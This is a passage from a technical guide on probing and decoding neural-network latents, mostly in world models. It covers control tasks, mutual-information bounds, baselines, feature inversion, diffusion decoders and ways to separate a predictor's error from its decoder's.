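| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large one could have reached its score mostly by memorising which words are usually nouns. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not help, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

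A driving version could assign a random "speed" to each of 200 junctions and test whether the decoder can predict it from latents recorded on later visits. A decoder that does this well can recognise junctions and memorise a number for each, so it might also predict real pedestrians' speeds from the typical speed at each junction. This control requires the same junctions in the training and test sets, unlike a test of whether the decoder works in new places.

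*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason for caution, because it found that control accuracy fell substantially for all three kinds of probe tested when the experimenters replaced the trained language model with one that had random weights. If a control task measured only the probe's ability to memorise, the score should not depend on the network. A high control score can thus also mean that the latent makes words easy to identify.

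The same ambiguity affects comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Neither accuracy nor selectivity alone determines which layer represents grammar better.

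*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the latents. One way to compute this is to fit the probe on a small part of the data, add up its loss on the next part, include that part in the training data and repeat. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well ends up with a large total, even if its final accuracy is high. The measure also doesn't require the tester to tune the probe's size for selectivity.

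A control task is most useful to a tester as a warning. If the decoder does well on it, the next step is to fit a smaller decoder and check whether accuracy on the real task stays high, as it did with 10 hidden units.

### A lower bound on the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for small probes. Their argument relies on a bound that applies to any decoder that outputs probabilities.

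Let $S$ be the quantity of interest, such as what a pedestrian is doing, and $Z$ the latent. The entropy $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about $S$, in bits, before anyone looks at the latent. The conditional entropy $H(S \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of the latent. Their difference is the mutual information, $I(S;Z)$.

Nobody can compute $H(S \mid Z)$ directly, because that requires the true probabilities $p(s \mid z)$. A decoder supplies approximate probabilities $q(s \mid z)$ instead. Its cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2 q$ for the true value, and it splits into two parts:

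$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{CE}(q) &= \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(S \mid Z)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(S \mid Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(S \mid Z)}{q(S \mid Z)}\right] \\
&= H(S \mid Z) + \text{the decoder's own error}.
\end{aligned}$$

The decoder's own error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. To see why, write it as the average of $-\log_2 (q/p)$. Because $-\log_2$ is a convex function, this average is at least $-\log_2$ of the average of $q/p$. That average is at most 1, so the result is at least 0. Therefore $\mathrm{CE}(q) \ge H(S \mid Z)$, and

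$$I(S;Z) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z) \;\ge\; H(S) - \mathrm{CE}(q).$$

Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be standing, walking along the road, walking towards it or crossing. Then $H(S)$ is 2 bits. A small decoder gives the correct activity a probability of 1/2 in three quarters of the test frames, which costs 1 bit each time, and 1/8 in the rest, which costs 3 bits. Its cross-entropy is

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3 = 1.5 \text{ bits},$$

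so the latent contains at least 0.5 bits about the activity. If a larger decoder reaches 0.9 bits, the latent contains at least 1.1. At least 0.6 of the small decoder's 1.5 bits were then its own error and not a gap in the latent.

An accurate decoder can still give an uninformative bound. Suppose a decoder is also right in three quarters of the frames, with almost complete confidence, but gives the correct activity a probability of only 1/1,024 in the rest. The loss on each of those mistakes is 10 bits, so the cross-entropy is about 2.5 bits. The bound is then −0.5 bits, but mutual information is never negative anyway. The tester can often correct such overconfidence by using the validation set to adjust the decoder's probabilities.

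For a continuous quantity with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the bound follows from the $R^2$ score:

$$I(S;Z) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 0.75 corresponds to at least 1 bit, and 0.94 to about 2.

A decoder's success on unseen episodes therefore proves, up to sampling error, that the information is present. Training loss does not count for the bound, because a decoder can lower it by memorising. A high cross-entropy on unseen episodes does not prove that the information is absent, because the decoder may be entirely responsible for it. Trying several larger decoders can make absence more plausible but cannot prove it. A tester can sometimes prove absence, for example by showing that the information never enters the encoder.

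Information can be "present" in a latent merely because it correlates with something the encoder did measure. If people walk faster near the station, a latent that identifies the station contains some information about their speed, even if the encoder never measured movement. A decoder can use this correlation to estimate speed in scenes like these, but it may fail in another town.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude from the bound that researchers should always choose the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. They see a false choice between saying that a representation encodes grammar and saying that the probe has merely learned the task, because a probe can learn the task from the representation only if the information is there.

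The argument is correct for mutual information, but it shows the limits of that measure. A latent never contains more information than the encoder's input. Pimentel and colleagues prove that the language model BERT preserves all the information in a sentence, on the mild assumption that no two sentences get identical vectors. By this measure, BERT is no better than the raw text, and they accept that the field needs a formal account of how easy information is to extract.

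The right decoder size thus depends on the question. A tester who wants to know whether the encoder has discarded a pedestrian's speed should use the strongest decoder the data can support. A decoder about as powerful as the next module's first layers is more informative about whether that module could easily read the speed. Testers can answer both questions by reporting the error for several decoder sizes.

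### Baselines

An error of 20 mm means little without a comparison. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) tested whether four encoders pretrained on video could locate a robot's hand and an object in a simulated scene, using a linear probe to read both positions from the frozen latents. For comparison, they also predicted the average position every time and decoded the positions from raw pixels.

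| Source of the prediction | Object error (mm) | Hand error (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 189.0 | 210.5 |
| Raw pixels | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| VideoPrism | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 9.8 | 11.4 |

The dataset mean shows how well a decoder can do without any latent. VideoPrism reduces the hand error by a factor of about 10 relative to this baseline, but raw pixels already reduce it by a factor of 6, so the encoder adds only a further factor of 1.6. For the object, raw pixels do much worse, and the four encoders reduce the raw-pixel error by factors of 4.0 to 8.6. The object result is therefore much better evidence that the encoders make position easier to read.

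Alrasheed and colleagues sensibly use the table only to check that encoders trained on real video can work on simulated images. The numbers have no margins of error, so the 0.9 mm difference between the two V-JEPA models on the hand isn't enough to rank them.

Another useful baseline is the same encoder with random weights, which shows how much a decoder can read from the architecture alone, without training the encoder. Pimentel and colleagues suggest a more targeted comparison using a control function, which reduces the latent to something simpler, such as the identity of the word. The tester then measures how much more information the full latent provides. For part-of-speech tagging, BERT's representations provided more information than such a control in only 5 of 11 languages. High probe accuracy could therefore have come mostly from knowing which word it was. The driving equivalent would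 compare the full latent with the car's location alone.

The task's tolerance also matters when judging a probe's error. In the cube experiment, Chen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the cube ended within 4 cm of its goal, so a probe error of 1.3 cm is good and 10.5 cm is poor. But the probe's error does not limit what the planner can do. Their improved world model had a probe error of 5.1 cm with photographic backgrounds and still succeeded in 78% of attempts. Some attempts began with the cube already within 4 cm, and the planner compares latents with each other without computing a position in centimetres.

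### Set-ups in recent world-model research

World-model papers from 2026 mostly use small decoders for numbers and transformers for images, though sizes vary widely even within one paper. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), for example, uses a decoder with three main stages for a maze task and one with 12 transformer blocks for robot images.

| Paper | Decoder | Output |
|---|---|---|
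| Chen and colleagues | Two-layer network | Positions in cm, and whether the robot is holding an object |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two-layer network, 512 hidden units | Positions, orientations and velocities |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four transformer blocks, width 256 | Image |
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Two convolution stages and one linear layer | Position in a maze |
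| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | 12 transformer blocks, width 1,024 | Image |

Zhang and colleagues' procedure is easy to copy. They froze the world model, encoded every frame of the probing recordings and fitted the decoders to the resulting latents, making 25 passes through the data in most environments. The fitting sets ranged from 160,000 to 500,000 samples. They report the squared error divided by the variance of the target, which equals $1 - R^2$. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. Dividing by the variance puts errors in metres and radians on one scale, but a tester who needs to know whether a robot will miss a cup should also report the error in millimetres.

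One world model has several levels, each of which computes its latent from the level below and predicts further ahead. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, the robot's position was easy to decode at every level, but its leg pose became harder to decode at higher levels. Decoder size does not explain this difference, because the probes had the same design at each level. The leg pose is at least less accessible at the higher levels, although a stronger decoder might recover more of it.

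Checks on image decoders, which the next section covers, are often looser. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) tracked one held-out image per environment and showed that its reconstruction improved as the decoder trained. This is a reasonable check that the decoder works, but one image per environment cannot show how often it fails.

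### Refitting after retraining

A decoder is specific to one set of network weights. If developers retrain the upstream module, the new latent may contain the same information in different places, and the old decoder will decode it incorrectly.

The world models of Zhang and colleagues illustrate why. Training rewards latents that are predictable and whose distribution is close to an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. Rotating such a distribution leaves it unchanged, and rotating the true and predicted latents together leaves the distance between them unchanged. The training loss is therefore the same for a latent $z$ and its rotated version $Qz$, and which one a training run finds depends on chance.

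Suppose the old latent has two numbers, speed followed by distance, and the probe has weights $w = (1, 0)$, so it reads the speed. After retraining, the two numbers have changed places. The old probe now outputs the distance and labels it as speed. A new fit finds the weights $(0, 1)$ and recovers the speed exactly. In general, the probe for the rotated latent is $Qw$, because

$$(Qw)^\top (Qz) = w^\top Q^\top Q z = w^\top z.$$

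Real retraining usually changes more than the rotation, so correcting for the rotation is not enough, and the tester has to record new latents and fit the decoder again. An outdated decoder can be hard to spot because the shapes still match and it still runs. Its output can also look plausible, since a distance of 1.4 m misread as a speed of 1.4 m/s is an ordinary walking speed. Storing an identifier for the network's weights with each decoder prevents testers from using it with the wrong weights.

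After light fine-tuning, the old decoder may still work, which can be checked on a few labelled validation episodes. If its error has risen, refitting it with the same data split, decoder size and training settings helps to show why. An error that returns to its old level means the information is still there but encoded differently. If the error stays high, the information has been lost or has become harder to decode. Repeating the fit from several random starts shows how much of a small change in error comes from the fitting itself. Some tests of a single module deliberately keep the decoder fixed, as a later section describes.

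## Decoding a latent representation into an image

Wu and colleagues' decodable networks, described earlier, learned during training to rebuild their inputs from each layer. Feature inversion does the same for a finished network, using a post-hoc decoder. A decoded image can reveal things nobody thought to probe for, but it is harder to interpret than a single number because the decoder fills in part of the image from what it learned in training.

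### Why blur marks missing information

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) introduced the standard method in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*. They froze AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers, and trained a separate inverse network for each layer they studied. Each inverse network takes its layer's output, repeatedly doubles the height and width, and produces a colour image. Training minimises the squared difference between the pixels of this image and those of the original.

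For a latent $z$, let $m(z) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$ be the average of all images $x$ that could have produced it, weighted by how common they are. The expected error of a decoder $g$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - g(z)\|^2 \mid z\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\|x - m(z)\|^2 \mid z\big] + \|m(z) - g(z)\|^2.$$

The cross term is zero because $x - m(z)$ averages to zero. The decoder can change only the last term, which is zero when $g(z) = m(z)$, so an ideal decoder outputs the average image, pixel by pixel.

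Suppose a latent encodes a pedestrian's distance but not which side of the road the pedestrian is on, and both sides are equally likely. The pedestrian is black (0) and the background is white (1). If the decoder always draws the pedestrian on the left, its squared error at each pixel in either position is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 0.5. If it draws a grey figure (0.5) on both sides, the squared error at those pixels is always 0.25, so training pushes the decoder towards drawing two grey figures. If 90% of pedestrians were on the right, the right-hand figure would be almost black and the left-hand one barely visible.

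Blur is therefore a sign that the latent does not determine some details of the image, although a weak decoder also produces blur. Sharp content is less reliable evidence of what the latent contains, because it may come from regularities in the training images. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained networks to reconstruct colour images from hand-designed features computed from greyscale photographs. The networks often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, left some areas such as people grey, and occasionally chose a wrong colour. A green lawn in a decoded image is therefore not evidence that the latent contains colour information.

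A sharper image can be less accurate. An older method searches for an image whose features match the latent. For AlexNet's upper layers, its images were sharper than those from the inverse networks, but they lost the original colours and positions and had much higher pixel error. The inverse networks recovered colours and rough outlines even from AlexNet's predicted class probabilities.

### A triangle whose orientation disappears

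Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, provide an unusually clean example of blur. They trained a world model on images of an asymmetric triangle that moves and turns on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels. The training loss was

$$L = \|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat{a}_t - a_t\|^2,$$

where $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next latent and $\hat{a}_t$ is an estimate of the action, computed from the latents before and after it. The triangle moved and turned in every version of the experiment. Only the content of the action changed. Ivashkov and colleagues then froze each encoder and fitted a decoder to its latents.

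| What the action controls | Decoded image |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The same average pattern for every frame |
| Position | A round blob in the correct place |
| Position and rotation | A sharp triangle in the correct place and orientation |

If rotation is random, the model can't predict it, so keeping the triangle's orientation in the latent raises the first term of the loss. Orientation doesn't help to recover the action either, so keeping it doesn't lower the second term. The encoder therefore drops orientation, and the decoder averages the triangle over all orientations, which produces the blob. Without any control, the encoder maps every image to nearly the same latent, and $m(z)$ becomes the average of the whole dataset.

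The sharp triangle also serves as a control. It shows that a decoder can draw the orientation when the latent contains it, so a weak decoder is unlikely to have caused the blob.

Blur is usually harder to interpret in realistic tasks. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a plain decoder for PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The decoder puts the block in the right place but blurs its rotation. A probe can show how much information remains in the latent. On the same task, Ivashkov and colleagues' two-layer probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.98 for the block's position and 0.88 for its orientation, so it could recover much of the orientation from their model's latent.

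### Inverting a network one stage at a time

Training a separate inverse network for every layer is expensive for large models. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, instead divided each network into stages and trained one small inverse module per stage. If $x_0$ is the image and $x_j$ the output of stage $j$, the inverse module $g_j$ minimises

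$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_{j-1} - g_j(x_j)\|^2.$$

It learns to recover the input of its own stage, which for most stages is another latent. To decode an image from stage $j$, the tester applies the modules in reverse order:

$$\hat{x}_0 = g_1\big(g_2(\cdots g_j(x_j))\big).$$

They applied this to four vision models:

- The Detection Transformer (DETR) finds objects. Its stages are a convolutional backbone, an encoder, an object stage that outputs one vector per candidate object, and a head that predicts boxes and classes.
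- The Vision Transformer (ViT) classifies images. Its stages are a linear map that turns each image patch into a vector, and an encoder.
- Swin is a variant of ViT with four further stages after the initial patches, at progressively lower resolution.
- DeiT III has the same architecture as ViT but different training.

If a network has $p$ weights in $n$ equal stages, direct inversion from every stage needs about $p(n+1)/2$ weights, because the inverse for a late stage must also undo all the earlier ones. Chained modules need only $p$ weights in total. For DETR, chaining reduced the weights from 358 million to 96 million and the training time per pass through the data from 114 to 51 minutes. Chaining hardly changed the number of weights for ViT, because its first stage is so small.

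The chain usually has a higher pixel error than a direct inverse network, but its images can be easier for the original model to recognise.

| Latent | Pixel error, chained | Pixel error, direct | Images classified correctly, chained | Images classified correctly, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, encoder | 0.0094 | 0.0075 | 60% | 60% |
| Swin, third stage | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 66% | 49% |
| Swin, fourth stage | 0.0291 | 0.0178 | 46% | 17% |

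Rathjens and colleagues explain that a direct inverse network fills gaps with grey averages, which keep the squared error low but don't resemble any specific object. In a chain, each module averages over latents instead of pixels. The average of a red bus's latent and a blue bus's latent may decode to a bus of one definite colour. The earlier rule about blur is therefore less reliable for chains, since a vivid colour can appear even when the latent doesn't specify one.

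For DETR, the chain's pixel error from the object stage onwards was higher than that of the dataset's average image. The decoded images still clearly contained the right kinds of object, so anyone judging by pixel error alone would have wrongly concluded that the latent held no information about the image.

#### Colour

Researchers studied colour by recolouring single objects in photographs, for example by making a stop sign green. Images decoded from DETR's backbone still had the new colour. It faded in the encoder and had almost disappeared by the object stage, where the stop sign was red again and a giraffe converted to greyscale came out yellow. In ViT, the new colours survived at every stage.

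If DETR discards unusual colours, recolouring an image should barely affect its detections. A tester can check this without a decoder. Rathjens and colleagues recoloured whole images and found no change in DETR's performance, while ViT's accuracy fell. The DETR result is consistent with its decoded images, but the comparison with ViT is loose because the two models had different tasks and test images.

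#### Detail and abstraction

Images decoded from ViT kept shapes, poses and backgrounds, while those decoded from DETR moved towards typical examples of each class. In DETR's images, a man wearing a tie gained a suit, a person with a raised hand became taller with the hand lowered, a horse turned to face the other way, and a row of bollards disappeared.

Rathjens and colleagues interpret such changes as DETR's own abstraction. This explanation fits the missing bollards but is more doubtful for the suit. People with ties usually wear suits, so an inverse module could have learned this from its training data and added one, just as Dosovitskiy and Brox's networks added green to grass. Rathjens and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to attribute a detail in a decoded image to one stage.

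They also replaced a random 20% of the vectors with noise. In ViT, the damage stayed in the corresponding patches of the decoded image. DETR's images became slightly more blurred and changed colour, but the damaged places were invisible because the standard inverse backbone filled them with plausible content. A powerful decoder can thus hide a fault. The damage became easier to locate only with a weaker inverse backbone that decoded each patch from a single vector.

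Further experiments suggested that DETR's convolutional backbone was a major cause of its abstraction. DeiT III preserved detail even though it was trained on different data from ViT, and DETR produced typical examples even when trained for classification. When Rathjens and colleagues removed the upper blocks of the backbone, colours and shapes became more faithful to the original image.

For a tester, decoded images are most useful for locating the stage where an error begins. In one case, DETR failed to detect a bicycle that was visible in the input. The bicycle had begun to fade in images decoded from the backbone and encoder, and was gone at the object stage. In another case, DETR detected a second fire hydrant that wasn't there, and the decoded images looked more like a hydrant at later stages. A review of 200 randomly chosen errors gave these patterns some further support.

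### Separating the latent's content from the decoder's

When a detail is missing from a decoded image, the latent may lack it or the decoder may be unable to reproduce it. Schneider and Vlachos' method, ClaDec, addresses this problem by adding a reference autoencoder. The autoencoder has the same architecture as the frozen classifier layers and their decoder, but its encoder and decoder are trained together to reconstruct the image. A tester then compares three images: the input, the autoencoder's reconstruction and the reconstruction from the classifier.

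For pictures of handbags, both reconstructions lacked fine texture, so that loss can't be attributed to the classifier. Only the reference reconstruction kept the bags' shades of grey, which suggests that the classifier ignores exact shades. In another example, the classifier misclassified a sandal. The image decoded from its third-last layer looked like a trainer and lacked the sandal's holes, but the reference reconstruction still looked like a sandal.

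The gap between the two reconstructions grew towards the classifier's output. The reconstruction errors were 1.93 for the classifier and 1.87 for the reference at the fifth-last layer, and 28.6 and 8.5 at the last layer. Schneider and Vlachos point out in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) that the reference is unnecessary when its images are almost identical to the inputs.

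Schneider and Vlachos also trained new classifiers on the reconstructions. Those trained on images decoded from the original classifier's last layer reached 89% accuracy, compared with 83% for those trained on the reference images. They take this as evidence that the explanations are faithful. The evidence is weak for that layer because it has only one number per class, so the decoded images mostly show the original classifier's prediction.

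A difference from the reference also doesn't prove that the classifier discarded the detail, because only the reference encoder was trained to produce a latent that is easy to decode.

#### Sampling images that share a latent

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, sampled from the images consistent with a latent instead of averaging them all. Anything that stays constant across the samples is probably in the latent, and anything that varies is not.

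Their method has two parts. An autoencoder first compresses each image into a code $e$ that contains nearly everything needed to rebuild it. An invertible network $t$ then uses the latent $z$ to convert this code into a remainder $v = t(e \mid z)$, which should contain only what $z$ lacks. Training makes $v$ follow a standard Gaussian distribution by minimising, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|t(e \mid z)\|^2 - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial t}{\partial e}\right|.$$

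To produce a sample, the tester draws a random $v$, runs $t$ backwards to get a code, and decodes the code into an image.

The idea is easiest to see with a code of one number, such as the angle of a face. The simplest invertible network is

$$v = \frac{e - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}, \qquad e = \mu(z) + \sigma(z)\,v.$$

If the latent determines the angle to within a degree, training makes $\sigma(z)$ about one degree, and all samples face the same way. If the latent contains no information about the angle, $\sigma(z)$ is as large as the spread of angles in the data, and the samples face in many directions.

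Rombach and colleagues applied the method to FaceNet, a face-recognition network. Samples from deeper layers varied more in pose, as expected for a network that identifies people. Glasses, however, remained in the samples from every layer. To test whether glasses affected FaceNet's output, the researchers edited single attributes of faces and measured how much the output changed. It was particularly sensitive to glasses and gender, so FaceNet may fail to recognise someone who has just put on glasses.

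The samples also look more realistic than averaged images. Rombach and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones (lower is better). Samples decoded from AlexNet's final output scored 27.4, against 352.6 for Dosovitskiy and Brox's method. Even an accurate average of many photographs doesn't look like a photograph, so the higher score doesn't mean the averaged images are inaccurate.

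### Diffusion decoders

Researchers now do much of this sampling with diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained a diffusion model that receives the latent at every step. This single decoder replaces the autoencoder and invertible network, and it produces different images from the same latent when the starting noise changes.

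They also checked that the generated images match the latent by encoding them again. For each generated image, they ranked a large set of real images by how close their latents were to the generated image's latent. The image that had supplied the original latent came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.00 for one encoder and 1.01 for another. This check can detect a decoder that ignores the latent, but not invented details that the encoder ignores. For example, a car with any number plate would pass if the latent contains nothing about number plates. Repeated sampling can reveal such details if the decoder varies them.

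The decoded samples depended heavily on the choice of tensor. Many image encoders have a main network followed by a small projection network that developers usually discard after training. Samples based on the main network's output preserved an object's scale and much of its background, while those based on the projection kept only the general content. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applied the same kind of decoder to a predictor's output to see which qualities of a hidden image region the prediction contained.

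Some later decoders are designed to match the latent more closely, and others to add more to it. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a decoder that steers generation towards images whose features match a target, though some of its images contain artificial black regions. The decoder in *RoboJEPA* (2026) is designed to add content. The world model encodes every fourth video frame, and the decoder generates the three frames in between, turning 5 latents per second into smooth video at 20 frames per second. The video is useful for following a prediction, but the movement between encoded frames is partly invented.

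Plain squared-error decoders remain in use, for example as the image decoder in *H-JEPA* (October 2026). *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) used reconstructions to interpret changes to a latent as well as its content, and found that certain rotations of an encoder's features systematically shifted the colours of the decoded image.

### When a convincing image means little

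The main danger of a strong image generator is that it can produce a convincing scene from a latent that holds little information. If the latent contains little more than "city street with pedestrian", a diffusion decoder can still produce a sharp pedestrian in a particular coat at a particular kerb, whereas a decoder trained with squared error would produce a grey smear.

Researchers who reconstruct images from brain scans have studied this problem closely. They translate brain activity into the latent of an image generator, which then draws what the person was looking at. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) explains in terms of probability why realistic results used to be persuasive. Let $T$ mean that the image's content really comes from the signal, and $R$ that the image looks realistic. Then

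$$\frac{P(T \mid R)}{P(\text{not } T \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid T)}{P(R \mid \text{not } T)} \cdot \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)}.$$

Suppose an older decoder produces a realistic image 60% of the time when it decodes the signal correctly and 2% of the time when it does not. Seeing a realistic image then multiplies the odds that the decoding is correct by 30. If a diffusion decoder produces realistic images 99% of the time whether or not it decodes the signal correctly, seeing one does not change those odds.

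*Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes how the errors can arise when the brain signal identifies only a category, such as "aeroplane", and the generator supplies the rest. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best result. A tester who shows decoded images should therefore fix the number of samples in advance and show all of them.

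*BrainBits* (2024) proposes a lower and an upper reference point for reconstruction scores. The lower one is the score of images that the generator produces without useful information from the brain, and the upper one is the score of images it produces from perfect latents. For example, a reconstruction score of 0.7 means little if the generator reaches 0.65 without useful information from the brain. The lower score was much higher than most people would expect, and on some measures the upper score was much lower than they would expect.

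The upper reference can also reveal a faulty generator. *Seeing Without Seeing* recommends giving the generator the true latent of a known image and checking whether it reproduces that image. Text-guided generators returned images with a similar meaning but a different appearance, an error that better decoding of the brain signal could not correct.

The same checks work at a module boundary. A tester can give the decoder latents from unrelated scenes and see whether the score falls. The tester can also decode the same latent with a squared-error decoder, which approximates the average of the possible images. Details that are sharp in the diffusion image but blurred in this average may not come from the latent.

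### Comparing actual, re-encoded and imagined frames

If a world model's predicted future looks wrong when decoded into an image, the error may come from the prediction, the decoder or the encoder. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) uses three rows of images to distinguish these sources of error.

LePlanner is a controller that proposes a series of actions, runs them through the frozen predictor of LeWorldModel, and corrects the plan according to the predicted result. A plan has five blocks of five actions each. The latents have 192 numbers, and Bansal and colleagues trained decoders that turn them into images of 224 by 224 pixels. The decoders play no part in control. For each block of a plan, the rows show:

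1. Actual: the true frame from the simulator, $x$.
2. Re-encoded: the true frame after encoding and decoding, $D(E(x))$.
3. Imagined: the decoded prediction, $D(\hat{z})$.

The tester first compares the actual row with the re-encoded row. The predictor affects neither, so any difference comes from the encoder or decoder. Bansal and colleagues attribute the missing detail to the decoder alone, but the encoder may also have dropped it. The tester then compares the re-encoded row with the imagined row. Both pass through the same decoder, so a new difference points to the prediction. If the tester compared the imagined row directly with the actual one, the blur that the decoder adds to every block could look like a prediction error.

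How much the rows can show depends on the decoder's quality, which differed greatly between the two tasks. In TwoRooms, an agent has to go through a doorway to reach a goal.

| Decoder and test frames | Squared error | Error of the average image | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms, new episodes | 0.000006 | 0.00193 | 324 times |
| PushT, split by frame | 0.00068 | 0.00482 | 7.1 times |
| PushT, 256 fresh frames | 0.00128 | 0.00473 | 3.7 times |

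The TwoRooms decoder is nearly exact. The PushT decoder shows where the block and the pusher are, but the blur in its images is not evidence about the world model. The PushT decoder's error almost doubled on new frames, which would be expected if neighbouring frames had leaked between the training and test sets.

#### The failure at the doorway

In one TwoRooms plan, the imagined row matched the actual row for the first block only. After that, the real agent went through the doorway while the imagined agent stopped at the dividing wall. The re-encoded row matched the actual row throughout, which ruled out the encoder and decoder as the cause of the mismatch.

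Bansal and colleagues also measured drift, the mean squared difference between the predicted latent and the latent of the actual frame. Drift was 0.101 in the first block and at least 1.85 from the second block on, about 18 times as high. The later blocks were incomplete and padded, so the size of this jump is uncertain. The agent's position in the decoded frames is better evidence that the prediction failed.

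In the images, the imagined agent is stuck at the wall while the real one passes through the opening, so the model missed a route that existed. This is the reverse of the paper's explanation, in which a smooth predictor crosses a wall when it should not. An abrupt change at the doorway may still have caused the error.

The episode still succeeded because the agent finished 15.5 pixels from the goal, within the tolerance of 16. Replanning limits the effect of such errors because the controller can start again from a real frame. In PushT, drift grew gradually over the five blocks (0.009, 0.029, 0.040, 0.063 and 0.074), and the imagined block stayed close to the real one.

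The decoders also made the planner's corrections visible. In one TwoRooms plan, three rounds of correction reduced the predicted distance to the goal from 1.30 to 0.19 (in the same latent units as drift), and the decoded endpoint moved towards the goal. These images show only where the model predicts the agent will end up, and the doorway case shows that such predictions can be wrong.

#### Limits of the comparison

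A difference between the re-encoded and imagined rows can come from the decoder rather than from a prediction error. The decoder learned from latents of real frames, so if a predicted latent is unlike any of them, the decoded image may be wrong in ways the re-encoded row doesn't reveal. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* reports a possible case, in which irrelevant blocks appeared in the wrong places in decoded images, and attributes them to hallucination by the decoder. Drift helps here because it compares latents directly, without using the decoder.

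Pixel scores can miss the errors that matter. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared images decoded from true and predicted latents for a planner based on LeWorldModel. The squared error was 0.0040 for images from true latents and 0.0097 for images from predicted latents. Images from predicted latents had a structural similarity of 0.983, where 1 means identical. The paper concludes that the planner's failures probably came from planning and not from a complete loss of information in the latents.

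A high similarity score does not show that small objects are in the right place. In TwoRooms, the average image contains no information about where the agent is in a given frame, yet its squared error is only 0.0019 because the agent covers so few pixels. To find out whether a prediction puts the agent on the wrong side of a wall, a tester needs a decoder that outputs the agent's position.

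## Measuring the error of a single module

A decoder that outputs positions can help a tester measure the error of one module in a chain, even if that module outputs only latents, as the predictor of a world model does. If a decoded prediction puts a block in the wrong place, the tester has to separate the predictor's share of the error from that of the encoder and decoder.

### Why latent distances are a poor grade

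A predictor's training loss looks like a ready-made grade. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained an encoder and a predictor together to minimise

$$\|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda R,$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is the latent of the real next image, $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is the predicted latent, and $R$ is a regulariser that pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution.

The squared distance has no physical unit, and its size depends on the scale of the latents. If an encoder and predictor both shrink their outputs to a tenth of their size, the squared error falls to a hundredth of its value, although the predictions are no better. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Without the regulariser, LeWorldModel's encoder mapped all images to nearly the same latent, which is trivial to predict. The prediction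 error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, while success on the block-pushing task PushT dropped from 92% to 2%.

The loss can even change while the weights stay the same. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports validation losses up to 300 times too high in a reproduction of LeWorldModel. The cause was a normalisation layer that rescales latents using stored averages, which lagged behind the changing weights. Recomputing the averages lowered one model's loss from 4.60 to 0.0086.

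Several papers remove the latent scale from the error by dividing it by another quantity in the same units. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) divides the error by how far the true latent moves in one step, and *JEPA-x* (2026) by the error of a predictor that holds the latent constant. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider instead compute the $R^2$ between predicted and encoded latents.

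These ratios make models easier to compare, but parts of the latent that vary a lot still dominate the ratios. If most of the variation comes from lighting, a predictor can score well while misplacing the block. A tester also can't compare such a ratio with a tolerance of 4 cm.

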